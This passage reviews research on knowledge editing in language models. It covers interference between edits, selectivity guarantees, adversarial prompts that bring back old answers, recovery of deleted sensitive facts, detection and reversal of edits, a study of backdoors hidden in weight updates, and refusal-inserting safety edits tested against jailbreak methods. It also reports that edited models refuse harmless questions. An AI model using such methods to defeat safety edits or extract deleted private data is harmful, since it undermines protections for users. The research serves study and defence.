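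These results contradict the paper's claim that the damage depends little on the editing algorithm. ROME ignores earlier edits and AlphaEdit accounts for them, and this difference fits the interference formula well. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ROME's success on ZsRE fell from 73% after 10 edits to 2% after 50. MEMIT's success was still 71% after 500 edits but fell to zero after 1,000.

Ren and colleagues also tested Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stores the new facts as text, retrieves the relevant ones for each question and adds them to the prompt. The table shows the results after editing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the whole ZsRE set in sequence. The last column covers questions that require using the new fact, such as those that reverse the relation or call the subject by another name. GRACE stores internal vectors outside the weights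 and substitutes them when a query closely matches a stored key.

| Method | Success | Generality | Locality | Using the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

The locality score again appears to measure accuracy, since the unedited model scores only 14.3%. AlphaEdit lost about two fifths of those correct answers, and SCR lost none overall.

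Storing a fact as text avoids interference in the weights, because adding one entry leaves the others unchanged. But answering takes longer than with edited weights, because the model has to search the store and process a longer prompt.

Liu and colleagues seem to find the opposite when they compare edits with external stores. On Llama 3 8B, after 10,000 CounterFact edits, the batch-equivalent AlphaEdit scored 71.4% on generality, compared with 13.8% for GRACE and 51.2% for IKE, which puts example edits in the prompt. But they didn't test SCR, and both papers find that GRACE rarely matches a reworded query to its entry. So an external store can do better or worse than an edit, depending on how it matches queries to entries and what it then gives the model.

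The two papers mostly measure different things. Liu and colleagues check whether the new answer is the model's top choice, and they measure general ability mainly with short classification tasks. Ren and colleagues let the model write freely, have another model judge the answer, and ask questions that build on the edit. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether their edited models can use the new facts in this way. Ren and colleagues didn't test the batch-equivalent update, so their results can't show that it fails.

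Removing interference between edits would probably not be enough to get a model to use the new facts. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, AlphaEdit scored 10% on questions that use the new fact after a single edit and 9% after the whole series, so almost all of the weakness was there before later edits could interfere.

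## Inputs chosen by an adversary, and the old answer beneath the edit

Most of the tests so far used prompts that nobody had picked to defeat an edit. An adversary can search for a prompt that triggers an edit where it shouldn't apply, or for one that brings the old answer back. Whether a guarantee helps against an adversary depends on which inputs it covers.

### Three claims about unwanted activation

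"This edit doesn't affect unrelated text" can mean that a random input rarely triggers the edit, that no input in a stated set triggers it, or that no unrelated input does.

For ROME, the total disturbance limits how many random inputs can receive a large share of the edit. The squared retrieval strengths of the sampled keys add up to 1/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), which is about 15.6 for a typical key in GPT-2 XL. Each key with a strength of at least 0.5 contributes at least 0.25 to that sum, so at most 62 of the 100,000 sampled keys, or 0.06%, can receive half of the edit or more. But a text has a key at every token, so the limit still allows an average of 0.6 such keys per 1,000 tokens.

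An editor can run the edited model on every prompt in a stated set and compare its answers with the original model's. The comparison is conclusive only for those prompts. If 10,000 randomly drawn prompts all pass, the editor can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of prompts from the same source would fail. Some failing prompts may still exist, and an adversary can succeed by finding one of them.

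To be sure that an edit affects no unrelated input, we need a worst-case guarantee. ROME's formula provides one only for keys with a retrieval strength of exactly zero, which real keys almost never have.

### Intrinsic dimension and the selectivity theorems

*Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on random inputs for a different kind of edit. That edit compares the vector entering the MLP with a stored direction and adds almost nothing unless the two nearly match. ROME works on the key, which is computed one step later, and has no such threshold. The theorems therefore don't cover ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

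The limit depends on how easily the model's vectors for two random prompts can be told apart. Let x and y be two vectors drawn independently from a distribution D. The intrinsic dimension of D at threshold δ is

n(D, δ) = −1 − log₂ P(⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ δ),

where ⟨x − y, y⟩ is the inner product of x − y with y. The probability P is the share of pairs that are hard to separate. If one pair in 1,024 is hard to separate, n is 9. Points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 have an intrinsic dimension of d at δ = 0, which is why the formula subtracts 1. For vectors of length 1, the inner product equals their cosine minus 1, so a pair is hard to separate when its cosine is at least 1 + δ.

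Suppose that the edit fires when a prompt's vector, rescaled to length 1, has a cosine of at least 1 − θ with the stored direction. If prompts come from a distribution whose rescaled vectors follow D, then

P(edit fires) ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2), with n = n(D, 2θ(θ − 2)).

Sutton and colleagues used θ = 0.005, so the edit fires for vectors within 5.7 degrees of the stored direction. Two such vectors are at most 11.5 degrees apart, so their cosine is at least 0.98. Two prompts that both fire the edit therefore form a hard pair. If the prompts are independent, the chance that both fire it is the square of the chance that a single prompt does, so the chance for a single prompt is at most the square root of the share of hard pairs.

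A wider gate lets an edit reach more rewordings, but it weakens the guarantee from this argument. If the edit fired at a cosine of 0.8, any two vectors with a cosine of at least 0.28 would be a hard pair, so many more pairs of prompts would be hard.

The theorem holds for every stored direction but averages over possible entered prompts. A companion theorem fixes the entered prompt and averages over random stored prompts. Each result is therefore a worst case over only one of the two prompts, although Sutton and colleagues describe the results as guaranteeing worst-case performance. Neither covers the case in which someone chooses the entered prompt to match a stored one.

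They tested the theorem by adding a block with 10,000 edits to each of three models, then giving the models 10,877 other prompts from an enlarged version of CounterFact. Mamba is a language model with a different architecture from a transformer.

| Model | Measured false activations | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.08% | 0.18% |
| GPT-J | 0.02% | 0.27% |
| Mamba 1.4B | 0.06% | 0.48% |

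The measured rates are below the limits, but the theorem doesn't fully explain why. It covers one edit at a time, and 10,000 limits of 0.18% add up to far more than 100%, so the total gives no useful limit. The limit also changes with the source of the prompts. The limit for Llama 3 8B was 0.07% when estimated from Wikipedia sentences, slightly less than the rate measured on CounterFact prompts.

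The intrinsic dimension is only an estimate, and it is far smaller than the number of entries in a vector. In GPT-J, it was 16.7 at the layer used for editing, where vectors have 4,096 entries. A sample of 20,000 prompts has about 200 million pairs, and even one hard pair among them gives a limit of 0.007%, so a sample of that size can't support a much smaller limit.

These edits interfere less with other text than ROME does. A single ROME edit raised the perplexity of the original model's own outputs by 3.6% on Llama 3 8B and 6.8% on GPT-J, compared with less than 0.1% for the thresholded edit. But Sutton and colleagues designed their edits to change the answer to one prompt and did not measure generality.

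### Random tests and chosen inputs

An edit can satisfy a limit on how often random inputs fire it and still fail every time on an input chosen by an adversary. For example, the stored prompt always fires the edit, but even a very small limit can hold because random sampling almost never produces that prompt. Other prompts that fire the edit may be just as rare in ordinary text and still easy for someone to write.

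*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that a linear classifier withstands random noise better than changes chosen by an adversary, by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. The same factor separates the random noise needed to switch off a ROME edit from the smallest key change that does so.

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) finds that many trained classifiers withstand large random changes to their inputs but fail after small chosen ones. The number of random trials needed to find such a weakness may grow exponentially with the dimension. For example, suppose that random noise added to an edited key in GPT-2 XL is five times as long as the shortest change that switches the edit off. The noise switches the edit off only if the cosine between its direction and that of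 the shortest change is at least 0.2, and in 6,400 dimensions the chance of that is below 1 in 10⁵⁵.

The paper also constructs a case without this gap, in which typical inputs lie so close to the boundary between classes that random noise also changes the result. So passing a test with random noise shows that typical inputs have some margin, but they may have almost none in a direction the test didn't sample.

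### From texts to keys

An adversary chooses a text, and the model turns it into keys. Even if a small change to a key would switch an edit off, there may be no text that produces the changed key. Changing a single token may also move the key a long way. No known bound appears to link distances between keys to differences between texts.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) has the closest result, a proof that different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at their last token. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, random initial weights and training by gradient descent. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two prompts had matching vectors.

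The theorem is about the last token of the whole prompt, so prompts that differ only after the subject can still share a key at the subject. Its main limitation for editing is that it sets no minimum distance between vectors, so two vectors can differ and still be close enough to retrieve almost the same fraction of an edit.

A worst-case guarantee would have to cover every key that an unrelated text can produce. This is easy for GPT-J's first MLP, which receives only the current token, so an editor could cover every possible text by computing the retrieval strength for each of about 50,000 tokens. In later layers, however, the key also depends on earlier tokens, so an exhaustive check would have to cover about 2.5 billion texts of two tokens and 125 trillion of three.

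One could try to avoid listing texts by limiting the length of a key. Let h again be the distance from k* to the hyperplane where the strength is zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|s(q)| ≤ ‖q‖/h.

Since h is never greater than ‖k*‖, this limit is at least 1 for any key of the same length as k*. Restricting the length of keys therefore can't exclude full activation by a key of that length. A useful certificate would also have to restrict the directions of keys.

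The certificate would also need a definition of "unrelated". The set of all reachable keys includes the keys of prompts that should retrieve the edit, so the certificate has to separate those prompts from unrelated ones before it can guarantee anything about either group's keys. People make this distinction by meaning, and nobody has a formula for it.

Even if someone solved both problems and proved that every unrelated key has a strength below 0.05, the model's answer could still change. A linear edit would add a small vector at nearly every token, and the later layers might amplify it. A gated edit avoids this problem because closed gates leave the answer unchanged.

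### An edit adds to the old association

The formula for retrieval strength also describes how an old answer can come back. The edited layer returns Wq + s(q)r, so subtracting s(q)r leaves Wq, the original matrix's output. The edit completely replaces the old value only at k*. At other keys, the old output remains, with some fraction of the edit added to it.

In the earlier example, the old answer led by 3 in score, and the edit could shift the scores by 10.6 at full strength. The new answer takes the lead at 3/10.6, or about 0.28, of full strength. If a prompt's key retrieves less of the edit than that, the model gives the old answer, provided the original matrix would still have produced it for that key.

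The old answer can also return when the edited layer retrieves v* perfectly. Other layers may still hold the old fact, and the gradient search makes v* just strong enough to outweigh them on the prompts used for editing. If another prompt strengthens those other contributions, the later layers can override v*.

An editor can tell the two failures apart by calculating the strength s(q) at the subject's last token. If it is low, the key missed the edit, and a different key or a gate might help. If it is close to 1 and the old answer still appears, the cause is elsewhere, and changing the key will not fix it. Text before the subject can cause either failure, but text after it does not change s(q) at that token.

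### Superficial editing

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, studied edited models that return to the old answer when extra text precedes the prompt. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to ordinary prompts but the old one in certain contexts. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct with three kinds of context, all of which mention the old answer.

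The table gives results for Llama on CounterFact facts. A return means the old answer was the model's top prediction, and each range covers the three kinds of context. MEND trains a separate network to calculate weight changes.

| Method | Success without the context | Old answer returns |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 29–49% |
| MEND | 98.3–100% | 34–35% |
| ROME | 100% | 38–62% |
| ROME, corrected code | 96.6–99.0% | 40–64% |
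| MEMIT | 100% | 37–53% |
| PMET | 94.9–99.5% | 39–70% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 35–73% |

These rates overstate how often edits in general fail, because Xie and colleagues kept only cases that met their definition of superficial editing when they built the test set. Fine-tuned models also went back to the old answer in 29% to 49% of these cases, so the problem isn't specific to linear memory.

To find the components responsible, the researchers ran each edited model with and without the extra text, then copied internal vectors from the run with the text into the run without it, one layer at a time. Copying vectors from early layers at the subject's last token made the new answer less likely but did not put the old answer ahead. Copying vectors from later layers at the prompt's last token put the old answer ahead.

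The extra text also weakened the new answer at the subject's last token in roughly layers 5 to 15. This is consistent with a drop in retrieval strength, which the study did not measure. The new answer still ranked above the old one there, so the old answer seems to gain its lead later, when attention adds it at the end of the prompt.

Xie and colleagues identified the attention heads (units that copy information between tokens) that contributed most to the old answer. Switching them off in the ROME-edited Llama lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. Doing the same in Qwen2.5-7B after MEMIT edits lowered the old answer's from 58% to 32% and raised the new answer's from 12% to 26%. The old answer stayed ahead in both models, so these heads are only part of the cause.

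The study concludes that the heads encode the original knowledge. A simpler possibility is that they copy the old answer from the extra text, since attention heads often copy words from earlier in a prompt. This would push the model towards the old answer whether or not any trace of the old fact remained in the weights. A useful control would be a context that mentions an answer other than the old and new ones. If the model switched to that answer just as often, the results would reflect its response to context and not a surviving memory.

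### Whether the old fact survives in the weights

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *One Mask to Rule Them All* by changing the weights instead of the prompt. They trained a mask, a fixed set of entries to set to zero in the edited matrix, on 3,000 CounterFact edits and then applied the same mask to edits it had not been trained on.

In GPT-2 XL, setting 10% of the entries to zero made the old answer more probable than the new one for 82% of unseen ROME edits, up from 0.2% without the mask. Across GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, the figure ranged from 68% to 82% for ROME and from 70% to 78% for MEMIT. The masked model's top prediction matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases.

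Some of this may come from the choice of test facts. The 1,700 test facts share only 204 old answers and belong to the same ten relations as the training facts, so a mask with millions of entries could learn to favour common answers. Even so, the result is strong evidence that the edited model still contains much of the information it needs to produce the old answer. It doesn't show whether that information is in the edited matrix or in other layers.

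Holmov and colleagues attribute the result to "overattention". They propose that the edit writes an unusually strong signal and later attention layers concentrate on it, which keeps the old fact out of the output. With ROME in GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the answer's score rose from 0.13 to 4.55, and attention in later layers also contributed more. The mask removed both effects.

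The update formula may explain why one mask works on so many edits. Because of C⁻¹, every ROME update favours directions that ordinary text seldom uses. If many edits rely on the same seldom-used hidden units, setting those units' weights to zero would weaken all those edits while barely affecting ordinary text. The fall in attention would then follow from the weaker signal. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one test would be to check whether the masked entries belong to units with small second moments in C.

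When the mask was active during editing, ROME's success fell from 98% to 38%. This shows only that ROME's standard update depends on the masked weights. Holmov and colleagues take it as evidence that edits in general depend on them, and propose using the mask to lock a model against unwanted edits. But a linear update can still insert v* exactly if each row of the matrix has at least one unmasked entry in a column where k* is nonzero.

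### Detecting and reversing edits from the weights

Someone with a trusted copy of the original weights can compare the two models and restore the old matrix. Without that copy, ordinary tests may not reveal an edit. In *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), inserting misinformation with ROME lowered Llama3-8B-Instruct's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only from 62.2% to 61.1%. A small classifier that used the model's outputs and internal vectors could detect ROME and MEMIT edits, but its user must know which facts to check.

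In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a way to identify an inserted answer from the edited weights, without a list of suspect facts. They made 600 edits and trained other weights in the model to name the inserted answer when given the edited matrix. On new ROME edits, the method identified 91% to 99% of the answers across four models. It worked for 91% of MEMIT edits on Qwen2.5-7B and 66% on Mistral-7B, but for less than 3% of AlphaEdit edits.

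Their method for reversing an edit uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from largest to smallest. A ROME update is a rank-one matrix. If it is large compared with the rest of W, it appears near the start of the sum, and removing the first few terms removes most of the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the rows of the largest term had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with those of the update. The table shows the results for ROME.

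| Model | Terms removed | Still gives the new answer | Gives the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 1.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 2.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 6.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 26.1% | 62.9% |

On Llama 3, the repaired models did as well as the edited ones on six tests of general ability. AlphaEdit's edits were again harder to remove. The best result on Llama 3 was 64%, which required removing 2,162 terms from each edited matrix, more than half of the total. Youssef and colleagues think that AlphaEdit's projection keeps its edits out of the largest terms.

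Removing the top terms also erases edits that someone wants to keep. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, train gates that shrink individual entries within those terms to reverse some edits and leave the rest. They assume another method has already identified the harmful edits. In one test they made 100 ROME edits in Llama 3 8B and tried to reverse 50. "Kept" is how often the model's next token after the reversal matched the edited model's on the other 50 facts, and "reversed" is how often it matched the original model's on the 50 selected for reversal.

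| Method | CounterFact, kept | CounterFact, reversed | ZsRE, kept | ZsRE, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all top terms | 31% | 79% | 4% | 79% |
| Edit the facts back with AlphaEdit | 91% | 76% | 86% | 61% |
| Trained gates | 84% | 76% | 87% | 73% |

Both selective methods keep far more of the other edits than wholesale removal does. On CounterFact, the gates have no clear advantage over editing the facts back, though they do better on ZsRE. With MEMIT on CounterFact, the gates kept only 55% of the other edits and reversed 59% of the selected ones.

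Low-rank changes may also be hard for general reviewers to notice. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reviewed summaries of weight changes made by fine-tuning. It flagged 40 of 47 updates that hid a harmful rule in a small model, with a false-positive rate of 2.2%. It found no such rule in a LoRA adapter, which, like a closed-form edit, changes a matrix by adding one of low rank. The study did not test closed-form edits, so this is only a hint about how well a reviewer would detect them.

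Like the selectivity limits, these detection rates are averages, here over edits made with methods the researchers chose. An adversary can pick a different method, and changing from ROME to AlphaEdit was enough to make tracing fail.

Well-intentioned edits leave similar traces. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) showed that comparing the weights from before and after an edit can reveal whom it concerned, even if it was meant to protect privacy.

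## Edits made for safety

An edit can make a model safer by correcting a harmful falsehood, removing a sensitive fact, or suppressing a whole kind of harmful answer. All three edits can use the same formula, but they have to affect very different sets of inputs.

| Aim | Inputs the edit must cover | Inputs it can miss without harm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a falsehood, such as the wrong dose of a medicine | The ways in which people ordinarily ask about it | Contrived prompts, because whoever forces out the old answer gains only a false statement |
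| Remove a sensitive fact, such as a home address | Every prompt that could draw out the fact | Prompts that would not have drawn it out before the edit |
| Suppress a kind of harmful answer, such as help with breaking into accounts | Every harmful request of that kind, in any wording or language | Requests that the model could not usefully answer anyway |

Average generality is a sensible measure of a correction, because each prompt that the edit misses causes only its own share of the harm. If 95% of the people who ask about the dose now get the right one, the edit has prevented about 95% of the harm. A deletion, by contrast, fails as soon as one person obtains the address. Suppression is harder still, because the requests share no subject, new ones keep appearing, and harmless requests often use the same words.

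### The coverage condition

An edit of rank m has no effect on a subspace of at least d − m dimensions in key space, as shown in an earlier section. This protects unrelated knowledge when the edit changes a fact, but it also means that a safety edit may miss some harmful requests. If all the keys of a harmful request lie in this subspace, the edited model answers exactly as the original model did.

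Real keys almost never lie exactly in that subspace, but a harmful request only has to come close enough that its keys retrieve too little of the edit. A safety edit therefore has to meet two conditions:

s(q) ≥ s₁ for every harmful key q that some text can produce, and

|s(q)| ≤ s₀ for every harmless key q that some text can produce.

Here s₁ is the strength that makes the model refuse, and s₀ is the greatest strength that leaves a harmless answer unchanged. The harmful key of a request is the key at the token where the edit should act, such as "hack". A harmless prompt must not exceed s₀ at any token, so longer prompts have more chances to set off a refusal.

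ROME's theorems establish neither condition. The limit on total disturbance restricts how many ordinary keys can receive a large share of the edit, but no similar limit applies to how many harmful keys receive too little of it.

Some safety methods deliberately enlarge the untouched subspace. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) confines the weight changes from safety training to the null space of keys for general abilities. *DNAlign* (2026) applies a similar projection to a control signal, to keep it from affecting neutral knowledge. Neither is a closed-form edit, but the linear limit applies to any weight change that leaves the protected outputs exactly the same. Such a change also has no effect on a harmful key that is a weighted sum of protected keys. Harmful requests share most of their vocabulary and grammar with harmless ones,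 so much of a harmful key may be a weighted sum of protected keys.

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) uses the null space the other way round, to preserve existing refusals. It samples harmful prompts and keeps later fine-tuning from changing the model's internal outputs for them. Coverage matters here too, since the protection should extend to new harmful prompts only if the sample includes enough patterns.

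### What more example keys do

An obvious remedy is to edit at many harmful keys instead of one. Suppose that an editor wants the same change r at each of m example keys. Scale the whitened similarities so that each example has a similarity of 1 with itself, and suppose that every pair of examples has a similarity of ρ. For a query whose similarity to every example is c, the exact batch update (EMMET's formula) gives a retrieval strength of

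s = c · m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The total squared disturbance over the sampled text grows by the same factor, m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). In the table, ρ is 0.5, the new harmful key is as similar to the examples as they are to one another, and the harmless key has a similarity of 0.2 to each example.

| Example keys | Strength at a new harmful key | Strength at a harmless key | Total disturbance, relative to one example |
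|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 2.0 |

Adding examples doubles the edit's strength at both the new harmful key and the harmless key. The ratio between the two strengths stays at 2.5, so for these keys more examples make the edit stronger but not more selective.

The edit has less effect on a harmless key that resembles only one of the examples. Its strength there is c/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which falls from 0.2 to 0.004 as the number of examples, m, rises from 1 to 100. Adding examples therefore weakens the edit's effect on features peculiar to one wording and strengthens its effect on features they all share. Harmless requests with those shared features, such as a teacher's question about how break-ins work, are most at risk.

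Every example receives the same r, so this update has rank one and leaves d − 1 dimensions untouched no matter how many examples the editor adds. The examples change the orientation of the untouched hyperplane. Only examples with different residuals can raise the rank and shrink the untouched subspace.

### Deleting a sensitive fact

*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) was an early test of deletion with closed-form edits. The researchers used ROME and MEMIT to delete facts from GPT-J, one at a time, and then tried to recover them. They counted a recovery as successful if the true answer was among 20 candidates, reasoning that someone looking for a password or an address can often try several.

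They collected candidates in two ways. The first converts the model's internal vectors at intermediate layers into token predictions, which requires access to the weights. The second rewords the prompt and samples answers. The table shows ROME's results on 587 CounterFact facts that the model answered correctly before the edit, using the more successful of two ways of reading the internal vectors.

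| What the edit aimed for | Recovered from internal vectors | Recovered by rewording | Accuracy lost on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meaningless answer | 37.7% | 29.0% | 3.8 points |
| A low probability for the true answer | 25.4% | 22.8% | 8.7 points |
| A specific false answer | 99.8% | 20.1% | 9.6 points |
| Uncertain predictions at intermediate layers too | 2.4% | 27.9% | 6.3 points |
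| A low probability on several rewordings | 60.7% | 29.3% | 6.2 points |

With MEMIT on ZsRE, reading the internal vectors recovered up to 89% of the facts after edits that aimed for a meaningless answer.

Making the intermediate predictions uncertain nearly stopped recovery from internal vectors but did not reduce recovery by rewording. Adding rewordings to the edit worked only when the attack used exactly the same ones. One likely reason is that the added rewordings were used in the search for the value, and changing the value cannot change how much of the edit another key retrieves. More aggressive edits reduced recovery by new rewordings, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 27.8 points.

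Some of these recoveries may be lucky guesses. Many CounterFact questions, such as those about a person's native language, have few common answers, so 20 candidates can include most of them. A fair comparison would be the recovery rate for a model that never learned the fact. Guessing would hardly ever succeed for an address or a phone number.

Deletion by editing is now common, and a survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes editing methods as extensively adopted baselines. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted 40 general-knowledge facts from Llama-2 7B by editing it to refuse to answer. They scored how much of the correct answer the model still gave, from 0 to 1. ROME reduced the score to 0.01 on the deleted facts, but the score was only 0.04 on the facts it should have kept, so the edits had broken the model. AlphaEdit scored 0.08 on the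 deleted facts and 0.69 on the others. It was less selective with facts learned in fine-tuning, scoring 0.05 on the deleted facts and 0.25 on the others.

### Removing the old value for every key

A deletion can avoid the gap in key space by working on the values. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, multiply W on the left by a matrix D, instead of adding an update. Let the columns of M be the old values at the keys of the facts to delete. They choose D so that MᵀD = 0. Then for every key q,

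Mᵀ(DWq) = 0.

The edited matrix can no longer produce any component along the old values for any input, whereas the edits of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit weaken as a key's retrieval strength falls. The constraint also removes those directions from harmless outputs that use them. It covers only the edited matrices, so other parts of the model may still supply the fact. A reworded prompt may always have retrieved the fact through a different direction.

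On CounterFact in Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 facts at a time, this closed-form version reduced the average probability of the original answer to zero, whereas ROME left it at 24.4%. For larger sets, Lin and colleagues use gradient descent to find an additive update, and they replace the exact constraint with a penalty on the old values. That version isn't closed-form and lacks the guarantee for every key. The table shows its results for 1,000 CounterFact facts in Llama-3.2-3B.

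| Method | Original answer, edited prompt | Original answer, reworded prompt | Accuracy on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| MEMIT | 13.8% | 14.5% | 17.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4% | 10.2% | 15.7% |
| ZeroUnlearn, gradient version | 0.0% | 5.1% | 12.4% |

AlphaEdit almost eliminates the original answer on the edited prompts but only halves its probability on reworded ones. The gradient version lowers the probability further on both, but it also reduces accuracy on neighbouring facts by two fifths. On ZsRE, neither comes close to deleting the facts. AlphaEdit lowers the probability of the original answer from 33.8% to 27.7%, and the gradient version lowers it to 25.3%.

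### Choosing layers by mechanism

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) kept the idea that certain MLP layers look up facts, but changed the weights by ordinary gradient descent rather than a closed-form edit. To choose which weights to train for facts about athletes, they looked for the layers where a simple classifier becomes able to read the athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors, and they trained only the MLPs there. They compared this with choosing layers by causal tracing, which measures effects on the final answer.

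Researchers trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. To test whether the old facts survived, they retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts when the original edit had trained layers chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% when it had trained the fact-lookup layers. Models edited in the fact-lookup layers also gave the new answer to multiple-choice questions more often, by more than 40 percentage points.

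The result suggests that the choice of layers matters for deletion, even though Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing hardly predicts where an edit succeeds. However, the evidence from retraining comes from only one task, with three sports. On CounterFact, none of the edited models relearned the other half of the facts, so the test could not distinguish between the methods.

### From gradient steps to closed-form refusals

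Deletion starts from a known fact, but to suppress a kind of harmful answer, an editor must first decide what to use as the key. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* that ROME and MEMIT do not apply directly, because they need an explicit subject, which harmful requests often lack. Their method, DINM, finds the layer where safe and unsafe responses differ most, then adjusts that layer's down-projection with a few gradient steps on a single example. DINM uses the associative-memory view to choose the matrix, but its update is not closed-form.

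To test DINM, they built SafeEdit from 540 harmful questions and 48 attack prompts meant to get past refusals. On new combinations of questions and attack prompts, the average share of safe responses rose from 43.5% to 86.7% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 47.3% to 96.8% for Mistral-7B. But DINM also appends a sentence to every request, telling the model to answer if the request is reasonable. The next table separates the effect of this sentence from that of the edit. Unlike the averages above, those in the table include the prompts used for editing.

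| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 44% | 46% |
| Added sentence only | 65% | 72% |
| Edit only | 82% | 80% |
| Both | 89% | 97% |

The sentence alone achieved about half of the total gain. Editing with one example changed the response to many attacks, but it also made the models refuse harmless questions unrelated to those attacks. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, the edited models usually began with an apology.

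*DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) applies MEMIT's formula to harmful requests. GPT-4 picks out the harmful word in each request, such as "bomb", and that word takes the place of the subject. The edited key is the average of the word's keys in five generated sentences, and the new value makes the model refuse.

Averaging over contexts makes the edit apply to more requests, but it also makes harmful and harmless uses of the word harder to tell apart. The value therefore has to be chosen to separate them, just as it has to be chosen to limit an ordinary edit to one relation. While searching for the value, DELMAN penalizes any change in how the model answers "What is a bomb?", which protects harmless questions only to the extent that they resemble that one.

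### EVA and its adaptive tests

*EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends DELMAN to models that also accept images. Like DELMAN, it uses a closed-form edit. It states its goal as exact insertion but uses MEMIT's approximate formula.

The researchers edited five language models using requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and tested them on HarmBench and three other collections. They used three automated attack methods, first reusing attack prompts made for the unedited models, then running the methods again on the edited ones. The table shows the average share of attacks that produced a harmful answer.

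| Model | Unedited | Edited, original attack prompts | Edited, new attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82.1% | 6.8% | 11.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4% | 1.2% | 11.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

These reductions are large, and they carry over to requests outside the editing data. On Vicuna-7B, the original attack prompts succeeded about 6% of the time on the three other collections, compared with 8% on HarmBench. But the new attack prompts raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B almost tenfold. These prompts also came from existing attack methods with unchanged settings, so the last column doesn't measure how well an attack designed specifically to defeat the edit would work.

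EVA assumes that every attack refers to a recognisable harmful concept, and that the model represents this concept in much the same way however the attacker disguises it. In support, the study plots harmful keys in two dimensions and finds that keys from different datasets overlap. The plots contain only harmful keys, so they can't show whether harmless keys lie in the same region. The assumption may also fail across languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) uses a least-squares edit to bring the model's response to harmful queries in less widely used languages closer to its response in English.

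EVA's comparisons illustrate both sides of the coverage condition, since poorly chosen keys missed more harmful requests and did more damage elsewhere. When Llama-2-7B-Chat replaced the stronger GPT-4o in choosing the harmful words, the success rate of one attack on the edited Llama-2 rose from 0.25% to 1.75%, and the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 6.31 to 5.39 out of 10.

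With images, the number of edited keys mattered even more. The editor can insert the refusal at the keys of one or more image tokens, each of which represents part of the picture. On InternVL3.5-8B, the results were:

| Image tokens edited | Successful attacks | General image-understanding score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 69.1 |
| 1 | 3% | 69.3 |
| 2 | 1% | 45.4 |
| 3 | 0% | 19.7 |

Editing the third token stops the remaining attacks, but the model loses most of its usefulness. On another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, editing a random image token also stopped every attack, but the general score fell from 56.9 to 10.4. A low attack rate is therefore weak evidence that an edit succeeded unless the model is also tested on harmless inputs.

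The choice of refusal also affects how often attacks succeed. One attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 0.75% of attempts when every harmful word led to the same short refusal, and on 21.25% when refusals were tailored to each request. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to a more consistent training signal. Another possible reason comes from the linear formula, in which a new harmful key receives a weighted sum of the residuals of all the examples. These residuals reinforce one another if they point in similar directions and partly cancel otherwise.

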